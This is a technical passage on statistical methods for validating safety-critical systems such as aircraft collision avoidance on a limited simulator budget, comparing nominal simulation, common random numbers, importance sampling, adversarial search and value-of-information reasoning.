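Some real comparisons involve large differences in risk. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS, now mandatory on large airliners, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.008 from one of 0.001 takes only about 1,400 runs per design. Tuning TCAS's successor, ACAS X, meant choosing among designs that are much more alike. Its developers had to balance a large penalty for collisions against smaller ones for issuing, strengthening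 and reversing advisories, and the paper notes that a surrogate model makes this tuning more efficient.

### Frontiers produced by luck

Suppose ten designs all have a failure probability of 0.001 and differ only in efficiency. The true frontier contains only the most efficient one. If each design gets 1,000 runs, an average of 3.7 designs will have no failures and look perfectly safe. In 63% of such comparisons, at least one less efficient design joins the apparent frontier because it happened to fail less often, so the plot shows a trade-off between safety and efficiency that doesn't exist.

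Luck can also hide a real trade-off. In the small example, suppose ten designs have failure limits from 2.6 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1, and each costs more than the last. Their failure probabilities fall from 0.0047 to 0.0002, so all ten belong on the frontier. After 1,000 runs each, only about 3.4 appear to belong there, on average, because once a design has no observed failures, every more expensive one seems to add cost without improving safety. A manager who picks the cheapest design with no observed failures ends up with a failure probability above 0.001 in 45% of tests.

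A test can wrongly classify a design on the true frontier as dominated, or a dominated design as being on the frontier. *Finding the non-dominated Pareto set for multi-objective simulation models* (Lee, Chew and colleagues, 2010) defines both errors. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) combines them into a *misidentification rate*, the proportion of designs that the test classifies wrongly. This rate averages about 8% in the first example and 66% in the second.

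More runs don't help if two designs tie on a measure. An exercise in *Policy Validation* scores four policies on three measures, where higher is better. One scores 2.7, 1.1 and 2.8, and another scores 5.3, 6.0 and 2.8. The second dominates the first, but they tie on the third measure. If a tester estimated the scores from random runs, the first policy would come out ahead on that measure about half the time and would then seem to belong on the frontier. *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), which looks for the best language-model configurations on a fixed budget, assumes there are no such ties because exact identification is not statistically well posed when a gap is zero.

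### Running every design on the same disturbances

Part of the noise in a comparison comes from giving one design harder runs than another. A tester can remove it by testing every design under the same starting conditions and disturbances, a technique called *common random numbers*. In the aircraft problem, the tester would replay the same starting state and forty random accelerations with each policy.

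Only runs in which one design passes and the other fails now affect the comparison. Suppose the failure probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0005, and every disturbance that makes the safer design fail also makes the other fail. The designs then disagree in one run out of 2,000, and the less safe design is always the one that fails. Six such disagreements are enough for significance at the 5% level, because if the designs were equally safe, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. For an 80% chance of at least six disagreements, the expected number must be 7.9, which takes about 16,000 runs per design instead of 47,000.

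The saving shrinks as the designs' failures overlap less. If they share only half of the safer design's failures, the comparison takes about 31,000 runs per design, and if they share none, it takes the full 47,000. The textbook's two kinds of policy fail in partly different situations. The dynamic-programming policy can't avoid some collisions when little time is left, while the rule of thumb also has a high risk in many states with more than 20 seconds to go.

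Using common random numbers also changes the apparent frontier. If the ten equally safe designs all fail on the same disturbances, they have the same number of failures, and only the most efficient one remains on the frontier. For the ten designs with different limits, the average number that appear on the frontier rises from 3.4 to 4.2.

The remaining errors affect every design at once. A shared batch of 1,000 disturbances has a 37% chance of causing no failures in any of the ten equally safe designs, so all ten would appear never to fail. *A sampling criterion for constrained Bayesian optimization with uncertainties* (2021) uses the same 300 random inputs for every design, which makes the error consistent between designs but leaves some bias in the estimates.

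Measured savings vary widely. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) simulated a treatment to prevent maternal deaths, reaching either 10% or 90% of women, and compared each scenario with no treatment. Common random numbers reduced the number of simulations needed by factors of 38 and 3. The paired results were less alike at 90% coverage, as expected when scenarios differ more. In a simulation of runway scheduling, *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) reports a variance reduction of only 10.2%.

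Some of the difference may come from how the simulators assign their random numbers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that giving two runs the same seed doesn't ensure that matching events get the same random numbers if all events draw from one central sequence. If one design causes an extra event that uses a random number, every later event in that run gets a different number from its match in the other. Tying each random number to a particular event, such as the gust in second 12, prevents this.

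An adversarial search can look directly for cases where two designs disagree. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes differential stress testing, which the ACAS X validation team used to compare prototypes with TCAS in simulated encounters. Like other adversarial searches, it finds failures to repair but doesn't show which system fails more often.

### Sharing a proposal distribution

Common random numbers work even better when the shared disturbances come from a good importance-sampling proposal. In the small example, suppose one design fails above 3.09 and another fails above 3.29. If the disturbances are drawn from the curve centred on 3.09, about 8% fall between the two limits, where only the first design fails. About 100 calls per design then give an expected 7.9 disagreements, which would take 16,000 nominal runs.

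Using the same proposal for both designs can reverse their ranking if they fail in different places. Suppose the second design instead fails below −2.88, which gives it a failure probability of 0.002, twice that of the first. The chance that any of 1,000 disturbances drawn from the shared proposal falls that low is about one in a million. The tester gets an accurate estimate of 0.001 for the first design, sees no failures for the second, and wrongly ranks the second as safer.

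The textbook's proposal for the aircraft problem carries this risk, because it favours starting states that are dangerous for the dynamic-programming policy and would undersample states that only the rule of thumb handles badly. Engineers who used it to compare the two policies could therefore underestimate how much better dynamic programming is.

If the tester knows where each design's failures lie, they can solve the problem by sampling from a mixture with one component for each design. With half the disturbances drawn from a curve centered at 3.09 and half from one centered at −2.88, 1,000 calls per design are enough to estimate both failure probabilities to within about 9%. But each design gets fewer useful runs. If ten designs failed in ten different places, an equal mixture could increase the variance of each estimate about tenfold.

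Another approach is to adapt the sampling to the design. *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities* (Budhiraja, Lu and colleagues, 2019) builds importance sampling into an algorithm that searches for the design parameters with the lowest failure probability. The method applies when failure depends on the average of many independent random variables, so it requires knowledge that someone testing a black box usually lacks.

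### Giving some designs more runs

Equal shares waste calls on designs that are clearly bad. *Multi-objective computing budget allocation*, the method that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2004, sends more runs to the frontier and its close rivals:

1. Run every design a few times.
2. For each design, estimate the probability that each of the others dominates it, and add up these probabilities. The designs with the lowest sums form the provisional frontier.
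3. Give the next few runs to the design whose extra runs would reduce the frontier's sums the most.
4. Stop when every sum on the frontier is below a target or the budget runs out.

They tested it on five designs with three measures each. The method reached its target after 297 runs on average, compared with 550 for equal allocation, and gave two thirds of the runs to the two designs on the true frontier. With 25 designs, it needed about half as many runs as equal allocation. But individual tests with five designs took from 39 to 638 runs. The method stops when its estimates look good enough, so some of the shortest tests may have ended early by luck.

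This version of the method doesn't work well when failures are rare. It assumes that results follow a bell curve and estimates the variance from the runs. A design with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so the method treats its failure probability as exactly zero and assigns no value on that measure to running it again. In the 25-design test, each design started with 15 runs. At a failure probability of 0.001, 98.5% of designs would still have no failures after those runs. A Bayesian estimate with a suitable prior would avoid a variance of zero, but most designs would still have no observed failures to compare.

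More generally, sequential allocation can also neglect a good design for the rest of the test after an unlucky early estimate. *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018) studies this problem in methods that try to find the single best design. Because of it, equal allocation makes fewer wrong choices once the budget is large enough, although the sequential methods do much better in many experiments with ordinary budgets.

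Allocation methods can also be hard to combine with common random numbers. *Bayesian multi-objective optimization for stochastic simulators* (2022) points out that several of them, including Lee and colleagues', assume no correlation between designs, whereas common random numbers work by creating that correlation. *Ranking and Selection* (2014) offers a sequential procedure for correlated results, but the procedure ranks designs on only one measure.

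Methods built for rare events still need many runs. Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best arm identification in rare events*, look for the option with the highest average reward when rewards occur about once in 1,000 trials, as with clicks on an advertisement. With a 1% chance of error allowed, an existing adaptive method took an average of 0.93 million trials to choose among three options and 2.03 million to choose among five, or 93 and 203 times a budget of 10,000. These totals depend on how close the options' average rewards are. Their own method took up to 13% more trials across their experiments but needed much less computing time.

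### Screening out the worst designs

Removing bad designs takes far fewer runs than finding the best one. Suppose a tester runs each of ten designs 300 times, which is enough to compare their efficiency, and drops every design that fails at least twice. This uses 3,000 calls and removes 80% of designs with a failure probability of 0.01 but only 4% of those with 0.001. If two designs remain on the apparent frontier, a budget of 10,000 calls leaves 3,500 for each, enough to distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from one of about 0.0045 with the usual power.

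This rule sometimes drops a good design. *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (Zhao and Eckman, 2026) gives a method that keeps every frontier design with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The tester calculates confidence limits for each design on each measure. The tester then drops a design only if another design dominates it even when the first has the most favourable values within its limits and the second has the least favourable.

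The approach was tested on 1,001 ways of arranging waiting space in a network of queues, with 50 runs of each. The aim was to minimize idle time while keeping the average wait below a limit. The approach's methods kept 51 to 58 arrangements on average, and the true best was among them in all 1,000 repetitions. A competing method kept 12 on average but included the true best in only 95 repetitions.

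Average waiting times are much easier to estimate than failure probabilities, and the experiments relied on roughly bell-shaped results. The method works with any valid confidence limits, though, including exact ones for failure counts. If exact limits are used for ten designs with 1,000 runs each and two measures, a design must fail at least 17 times before a more efficient rival with no failures can eliminate it. The threshold is this high because the method protects all the good designs at once, and as a result it keeps many bad ones. A design with a failure probability of 0.01 fails at least 17 times in only 3% of tests, and one with 0.02 does so in 78%.

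### Ranking designs by near misses

A graded measure such as miss distance provides information from every run, not just the failures. If both designs' results follow bell curves that differ only in their averages, distinguishing a failure probability of 0.001 from 0.0005 takes about 390 runs per design, compared with 47,000 when counting failures.

But ordinary runs can give the wrong ranking if the spreads differ. Suppose design A passes the intruder at an average vertical distance of 205 m with a standard deviation of 50 m, and design B at 250 m with a standard deviation of 70 m. Both distances follow bell curves, and a distance below 50 m counts as a failure.

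| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss distance | 205 m | 250 m |
| Fifth percentile | 123 m | 135 m |
| Failure probability | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Design B looks better on both graded measures but fails twice as often. After 1,000 runs of each design, B's average is 45 m better, with a standard error under 3 m, so the tester would be very confident in the wrong ranking.

Using miss distance to measure safety can also penalize efficient designs. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS chooses the weakest advisory predicted to provide enough separation, because stronger manoeuvres are more disruptive. A system that always ordered the strongest manoeuvre would usually score better because it would produce larger miss distances, even though many of them would be larger than safety requires.

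Measures that concentrate on the worst outcomes are safer than the average. One is the *buffered probability*, which Budhiraja and colleagues also minimize. It is the fraction of all outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average just reaches the failure limit. In the small example it is about 0.0026, compared with a failure probability of 0.001. It would rank designs A and B correctly, but it still depends on the worst few runs in every thousand, so it saves far fewer simulator calls than the average does.

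### What a safety requirement costs

A trade-off analysis needs far fewer simulator calls if the failure probabilities come from another source, such as importance sampling or an exact calculation. The runs then only have to measure efficiency, and the resulting curve shows how much efficiency falls with each improvement in safety.

In the small example, the failure probability is 0.002 at a limit of 2.88, 0.001 at 3.09 and 0.0005 at 3.29. If every increase of 0.1 in the limit adds 1% to the system's weight, each halving of the failure probability adds about 2%. The first halving prevents one failure per 1,000 runs and the second prevents one per 2,000, so the second adds about twice as much weight for each failure prevented. An authority could use these figures to decide whether to require a failure probability of 0.001 or 0.0005.

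A rough estimate of the failure probability is enough for this purpose, because the probability falls steeply as the limit rises. An error of 32%, the standard error from 10,000 nominal runs, changes the limit needed for a given failure probability by about 0.08, or less than 1% in weight. This assumes the engineers know how steeply the failure probability falls, which in the small example follows from the shape of the bell curve.

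## How should the calls be divided, and which method tells the most?

The best division of the calls depends on which results would change what people do. When deciding whether to deploy a system, 1,000 nominal runs are nearly as useful as knowing the exact failure probability if the feared failure rate is 0.01, but almost useless if it is 0.002.

### Information that can change a decision

Decision theorists measure the usefulness of a test by its *expected value of sample information*, which is the average payoff from deciding after the test minus the average payoff from deciding now. A test that could not change the decision has zero value, however precise it is.

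The *expected value of perfect information* is the same difference, calculated for a test that reveals the truth. *Value of Information* (2017), a paper on combining evidence for decisions in areas such as health policy, credits it to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and notes that it is an upper limit on the expected gain from any new data. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental decisions, says this limit is worth calculating even when the planned measurements will be far from perfect.

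Tests generally can't be ranked in a way that holds for every decision. David Blackwell proved in 1951 that one source of information is at least as good as another for all decisions only if adding noise to the first could reproduce the second. Ten thousand nominal runs are better than 1,000 in this sense, because a tester could throw 9,000 away. But nobody can turn nominal runs into the results of an adversarial search, or the reverse, so which of those two is better depends on the decision.

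### A deployment decision

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system's failure probability is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is higher. Deploying the system has a value of +1 if the failure probability is 0.001 and −20 if it is higher. Not deploying it has a value of 0.

Without a test, the average payoff from deploying is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so a manager who wants the highest average payoff holds the system back and gets 0. A manager who knew the true rate would deploy only in the 90% of cases where it is 0.001, for an average of 0.9, so perfect information is worth 0.9.

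After a test, deployment pays if the chance of the worse rate has fallen below 1/21, or 4.8%. For that, the observed number of failures, k, must be at least 2.2 times as likely at a rate of 0.001 as at the worse rate. The value of the test is

Value = Σₖ max[0, 0.9 × Pr(k | 0.001) − 2 × Pr(k | worse rate)]

where the 2 is 0.1 × 20.

If the worse rate is 0.01, then 1,000 nominal runs produce an average of one failure at the better rate and ten at the worse. Three failures are about eight times as likely at the better rate as at the worse, but four are slightly more likely at the worse, so the manager deploys after three or fewer. A system with the better rate passes this test 98.1% of the time, and one with the worse rate passes 1.0% of the time. The test's value is 0.9 × 0.981 − 2 × 0.010 = 0.863, which is 96% of the value of perfect information.

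If the worse rate is 0.002, 1,000 runs justify deployment only if none fail. The chance of that is 36.8% at the better rate and 13.5% at the worse rate, so the value is 0.9 × 0.368 − 2 × 0.135 = 0.061, or 7% of the maximum. With 10,000 runs, the manager can accept up to 13 failures. The chance of staying within that limit is 86.5% at the better rate and 6.6% at the worse rate, which raises the value to 0.646, or 72% of the maximum.

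| Nominal runs | Share of perfect information, worse rate 0.01 | Share of perfect information, worse rate 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0 |
| 300 | 63% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 7% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 31% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 72% |
| 30,000 | practically 100% | 97% |

The zeros are exact because a test can't change the decision if it is too short to justify deployment even with no failures. Justifying deployment takes at least 798 failure-free runs if the worse rate is 0.002, and at least 89 if it is 0.01. Dividing the budget into small equal shares can therefore produce several tests that each have no value.

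The percentages depend on the chosen odds and payoffs. If the chance of the worse rate were 2% instead of 10%, the manager would deploy without a test, and the test would be useful only for stopping a bad deployment. But if the worse rate were 0.002, a test of 1,000 runs would still capture only about 13% of the value of perfect information.

### Adding the other methods to the example

Importance sampling raises the effective number of runs. With a gain of 10, which is realistic in a favourable case, 1,000 calls are equivalent to 10,000 nominal runs and capture 72% of the value instead of 7%. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (Arief, 2025) reports a 4.1-fold reduction in samples on simulated driving scenarios. With a gain of that size over nominal simulation, 1,000 calls would capture about 41% of the value.

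A proposal that misses a failure mode can make testing worse than not testing. Suppose the worse system has the same failures as the better one plus a second mode with a probability of 0.001, and the proposal never reaches that mode. The estimated failure probability is then about 0.001 for both systems. A manager who treats this estimate as if it came from 10,000 nominal runs deploys either system 86% of the time, for an average payoff of −0.95.

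#### Searching for faults to repair

An adversarial search is most useful when engineers can fix the failures it finds. In *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss (2021) searched for likely failures in the aircraft trajectory predictor of a commercial flight management system still in development, so that the developers could deal with them before deployment.

Suppose the second mode in the deployment example is a fault that engineers can recognize and repair completely, and that a search finds it 80% of the time when it exists. In 8% of cases, the search finds the fault and the repaired system is worth +1. In the other 92%, the chance that the fault remains is 2.2%, which is low enough to deploy. The expected value is 0.08 + 0.9 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58.

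Nominal runs can also expose the fault, with a 63% chance in a thousand runs. The same calculation gives these runs a value of 0.23, compared with 0.061 for counting failures without examining them. For a larger fault, other methods can improve little on nominal runs. If the fault adds 0.009 to the failure probability, 300 nominal runs expose it 93% of the time.

A search that always found the fault would be worth 1.0, more than perfect information about the original system, because a repair turns a bad system into a good one. But if the search finds the fault no more than 55% of the time, finding nothing doesn't justify deployment, so the search's only value comes from repairs. At 50%, the search is worth 0.05.

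The expected reduction in p is the chance of finding a fault multiplied by the amount that fault adds to p. A 5% chance of finding a fault that adds 0.001 is therefore worth five times as much as certainty of finding one that adds 0.00001.

#### Doubts about the simulator, and other designs

Nominal runs estimate the failure probability only under the simulator's assumptions. *Value of Information* defines the expected value of partial perfect information as the gain from learning one unknown quantity exactly. Data about that quantity alone can't be worth more than this gain.

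Suppose there is a 3% chance that real gusts are 10% more variable than the simulator assumes. If they are, a system that fails at a rate of 0.001 in the simulator would fail at about 0.0025 in operation, and deploying it would lose 20. Even if unlimited runs established the simulated rate as 0.001, the expected gain from deployment would be only 0.97 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37. The maximum value of any number of simulator calls therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.33. If the chance of more variable gusts is 5%, deployment has an expected loss whatever the simulator results, and the calls are worth nothing until someone measures real gusts.

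Robustness runs are worth the simulator calls when a plausible change in the model would reverse the decision. A change that raises the failure probability p from 0.001 to 0.0011 would rarely reverse it.

Trade analysis needs at least two designs to choose from. Suppose the manager also has an older, heavier design with a certain payoff of 0.5. Perfect information about the new design is then worth only 0.45, because holding the new design back now yields 0.5 instead of nothing. 1,000 nominal runs still provide 94% of that value if the worse rate is 0.01, but none if it is 0.002, because then even 1,000 runs without a failure wouldn't justify choosing the new design over the old one.

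### Reliability after repair

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by how often a program fails after engineers have repaired everything the tests exposed. *Operational* tests follow the program's expected use, as nominal simulation does. *Debug* tests are those a tester expects to expose faults, so adversarial search is a kind of debug testing.

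In their model, a program's failures fall into separate regions. An operational test hits region i with probability qᵢ, and a debug test hits it with probability dᵢ. One hit leads to a repair that removes the whole region and causes no new failures. After T tests, the expected remaining failure probability is

- Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T for operational tests
- Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T for debug tests

With a single failure region and equal numbers of tests, debug testing is better if d is greater than q. If the same budget covers either T_D debug tests or T_R operational ones, debug testing is better when d × T_D is greater than q × T_R, provided d and q are small. A search that needs an average of 50 calls to reach a fault has a d of about 0.02, so at q = 0.001 it is better as long as each of its tests uses less than about twenty times as much of the budget as an operational test.

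When a program has several failure regions, debug testing can find many failures and still leave the program almost as unreliable as before. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep repairing faults that almost never matter in operation.

The best method can also change with the budget. In one of their examples, a program has one region with a failure probability of 0.001 and 19 with 0.0001 each. Debug testing divides its tests equally among 20 groups of inputs, one for each region. A test from the large region's group hits that region 5% of the time, but only one in 100,000 tests from a small region's group hits that small region. The table gives the expected remaining failure probability. The figures for 1,000 tests come from applying their formulas.

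| Tests | Operational | Debug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.00250 | 0.00226 |
| 1,000 | 0.00209 | 0.00198 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

Debug testing soon removes the large region and then finds almost nothing, while operational testing keeps finding the small ones. Frankl and colleagues admit that they contrived the example, choosing numbers so that operational testing would find a failure more often at 400 tests and still deliver the less reliable program. But the reversal at larger budgets should occur whenever a search is good at finding only some of the faults.

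Dividing the 1,000 tests equally between the methods leaves about 0.00198, the same as using debug tests alone. The 500 operational tests also provide evidence about the failure probability, which debug tests can't.

In another example, the target is a failure probability of 0.01 or less. The program starts at 0.015, with one region contributing 0.01 and five contributing 0.001 each. The debug tester runs one test in each of six groups, with a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. These tests find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six operational tests. But they reach the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the operational tests, because reaching it requires hitting either the large region or all five small ones.

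*Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) extends the model to programs whose faults vary. In its main example, debug testing and operational testing lead to the same average failure probability, about 0.00026, after 16,384 tests. But about 10% of the debug-tested programs still have at least one large fault, compared with practically none of the operationally tested ones. Someone buying a single program may care more about that 10% chance of a large fault than about the average.

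Pizza and Strigini conclude that the case for operational testing is stronger than earlier studies had shown. However, in their example, the debug tester has the same chance of finding any fault, 0.000135 per test, which is about a fifteenth of the chance that an operational test hits a large fault. The example is therefore weak evidence about a search that follows near misses and finds large faults in a few dozen calls.

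### Decisions and methods

Corso and colleagues recommend estimating the failure probability when the goal is acceptance or certification, and using falsification when the goal is to discover unknown failure modes. The table adds the budget and the remaining decisions.

| Decision | Most useful at 1,000 calls | Most useful at 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to deploy, if the rate might be 0.01 | Nominal simulation | Nominal simulation for about 3,000 calls, leaving the rest for other questions |
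| Whether to deploy, if the rate might be 0.002 | Importance sampling, if the proposal covers the main failure modes | Nominal simulation, or importance sampling for the last 28% of the value |
| Whether p is below 0.002 with 95% confidence | No assumption-free method; an upper bound if failures are monotone | Nominal simulation, with at most 12 failures |
| What to repair | Adversarial search, if near misses can guide it | Nominal simulation for the common faults, then adversarial search |
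| Which assumption to check | Reweighted importance-sampling runs; new runs for large changes in the physics | Reweighted nominal failures; new runs for changes in the physics |
| Which design to choose | Trade analysis of efficiency, with safety figures from another source | Trade analysis on shared disturbances, for differences in safety of about tenfold |

For the third decision, Arief recommends methods that certify an upper bound when the task needs only a bound, but not when it needs an accurate estimate. He also lists high-dimensional problems as a major challenge for these methods.

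### An illustrative plan for 1,000 calls

Suppose the tester doesn't know whether the failure rate is 0.01 or 0.002, and the simulator returns a graded score. One possible plan uses 300 calls for nominal simulation, 300 for adversarial search and 400 for importance sampling. These numbers are illustrative and would change with the system.

#### 300 nominal runs

These runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure if the failure rate is 0.01 and a 26% chance if it is 0.001, so a single failure is weak evidence of a problem. The table starts from the 10% chance of a worse rate used earlier and sets that rate at 0.01.

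| Failures in 300 runs | Chance that the rate is 0.01 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | Continue with the plan |
| 1 | 7% | Continue, and start the search near the failure |
| 2 | 43% | Use the remaining 700 calls for nominal runs |
| 3 or more | 88% or more | Stop and repair the system |

Seeing one failure lowers the chance that the true rate is the worse one, 0.01, from 10% to 7%, because a rate of 0.01 would usually produce more failures. If the worse rate is instead 0.002, even seeing no failures lowers its chance only to 7.6%, so the tester still needs the other stages.

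#### 300 calls for adversarial search

If the search finds a failure, engineers learn what to repair, and the tester learns where to centre a proposal. They have to choose whether to repair the system or finish the estimate first. A repair changes the system, so the 300 nominal runs no longer describe it. Using the last 400 calls for nominal runs of the repaired system would give an upper bound of 0.0075 at best. Unless the fault is serious enough to rule out deployment, it makes sense to finish the estimate before repairing.

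If the search finds nothing, the tester has no centre for a proposal and should make the last 400 calls nominal too. With the first stage, that makes 700 nominal runs, which capture 90% of the value of perfect information when the worse rate is 0.01. Making all 1,000 calls nominal would have captured 96%, so the unsuccessful search loses six percentage points.

#### 400 calls for importance sampling

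The tester draws 360 runs from a distribution centred on the failure the search found and 40 from the nominal distribution. Fixing these numbers in advance is at least as good as choosing the source of each run at random, as He and Owen note. In the one-gust example, the relative standard error is about 10%, small enough to distinguish a failure rate of 0.001 from one of 0.002 with few mistakes.

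An estimate near 0.001 supports deployment and one near 0.002 argues against it, but only if the proposal hasn't missed an important mode. The first-stage runs provide a check. If the estimate is 0.001 but three of the 300 nominal runs failed, the proposal has probably missed a mode, since three or more failures would occur only 0.4% of the time if the true rate were 0.001.

This check works well for large modes and badly for small ones. The plan's 340 nominal runs have a 95% chance of hitting a missed mode whose probability is 0.009, but only a 29% chance if its probability is 0.001. If the worse system has an extra mode of that smaller size, the plan is worth about 0.9 − 2r, where r is the chance that no stage reveals the mode, so the plan is better than 1,000 nominal runs if r is below about 0.42.

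#### Reweighting for robustness

The tester can reweight the last 400 runs to estimate the failure probability for gusts with a 10% wider spread, without more simulator calls. In the one-gust example, this gives the new probability to within about 9%. If the new probability would reverse the decision, the next step is to record more real gusts. Changes to the simulated physics still need new runs, and this plan has no calls left for them.

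### Keeping the final estimate separate

The final estimate should use runs that didn't help to build the proposal. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) analyses this two-stage arrangement, in which one sample determines the proposal and fresh runs from it give the estimate. Because the proposal is fixed before the fresh runs are drawn, they are independent draws from a known distribution, and the ordinary weighted estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every possible failure.

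Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues bound two sources of error separately. The sampling error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of fresh runs, while the error in the proposal depends on the sample used to learn it. They also study defensive mixtures, because proposals learned from data can be inaccurate in the tails.

Reusing the earlier runs can bias the estimate, for example if they include runs from the adversarial search, which usually can't be weighted correctly because their probabilities are unknown.

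Another mistake is to weight batches by their estimated precision. If two batches of 1,000 nominal runs contain one failure and three failures, pooling them gives an estimated failure rate of 0.002. But the estimated variance of each batch is roughly proportional to its number of failures, so weighting by precision gives the batch with one failure three times the weight of the other and lowers the estimate to 0.0015. A batch with no failures would appear to have no error and would receive all the weight.

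The bias is less obvious when the tester treats old runs as if they had come from the new mixture. The proposal's density is highest at its centre, so an old failure used to set that centre gets the smallest possible weight. With 40 standard normal inputs, the density at the centre is about half a billion times the density at a typical run from the same curve, so the old failure adds almost nothing to the estimate.

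Reuse doesn't always cause bias. If the tester weights each run by the distribution it was drawn from and fixes each stage's share of the estimate in advance, the average remains unbiased even though later proposals depend on earlier results. Those rules are hard to keep after seeing the runs. Hesterberg warns that choosing a proposal by its estimated variance in trial runs introduces some bias, particularly when there are many proposals. Even with only 400 calls in the final stage, reporting the nominal runs separately as a check is simpler and safer than adding the other 600 calls to the estimate.

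### Should all the calls be nominal?

Making every call nominal is easiest to justify when there are 1,000 calls and the failure rate could be 0.01. Nominal runs then capture 96% of the value of perfect information, so dividing the calls differently can improve the deployment decision only slightly. Nominal runs can also reveal unsuspected failure modes, and an outside authority can check the result without trusting the tester's choice of proposal distribution.

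The case against nominal simulation is strongest with the same budget and a possible failure rate of 0.002. The 1,000 nominal runs then capture only 7% of the value and often contain no failure for engineers to repair. A search and a reasonable proposal can improve on that without being very reliable. But if the simulator returns only pass or fail, an effective search and a reasonable proposal are much harder to find, and nominal simulation may still be the best choice.

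With 10,000 calls, the tester has less need to trade one method against another. About 3,000 nominal runs are enough to tell whether the rate is 0.01, and they have a 95% chance of hitting any given failure mode with a probability of 0.001, which closes the main gap in the smaller plan. The tester can then use 1,000 calls for adversarial search and 6,000 for importance sampling. With a gain of 10, the importance sampling would also be enough to tell whether the rate is 0.001 or 0.002. If the search gives no usable proposal, the last 6,000 calls can be nominal runs as well. The resulting 9,000 nominal runs capture 68% of the value for a worse rate of 0.002, compared with 72% for all 10,000.
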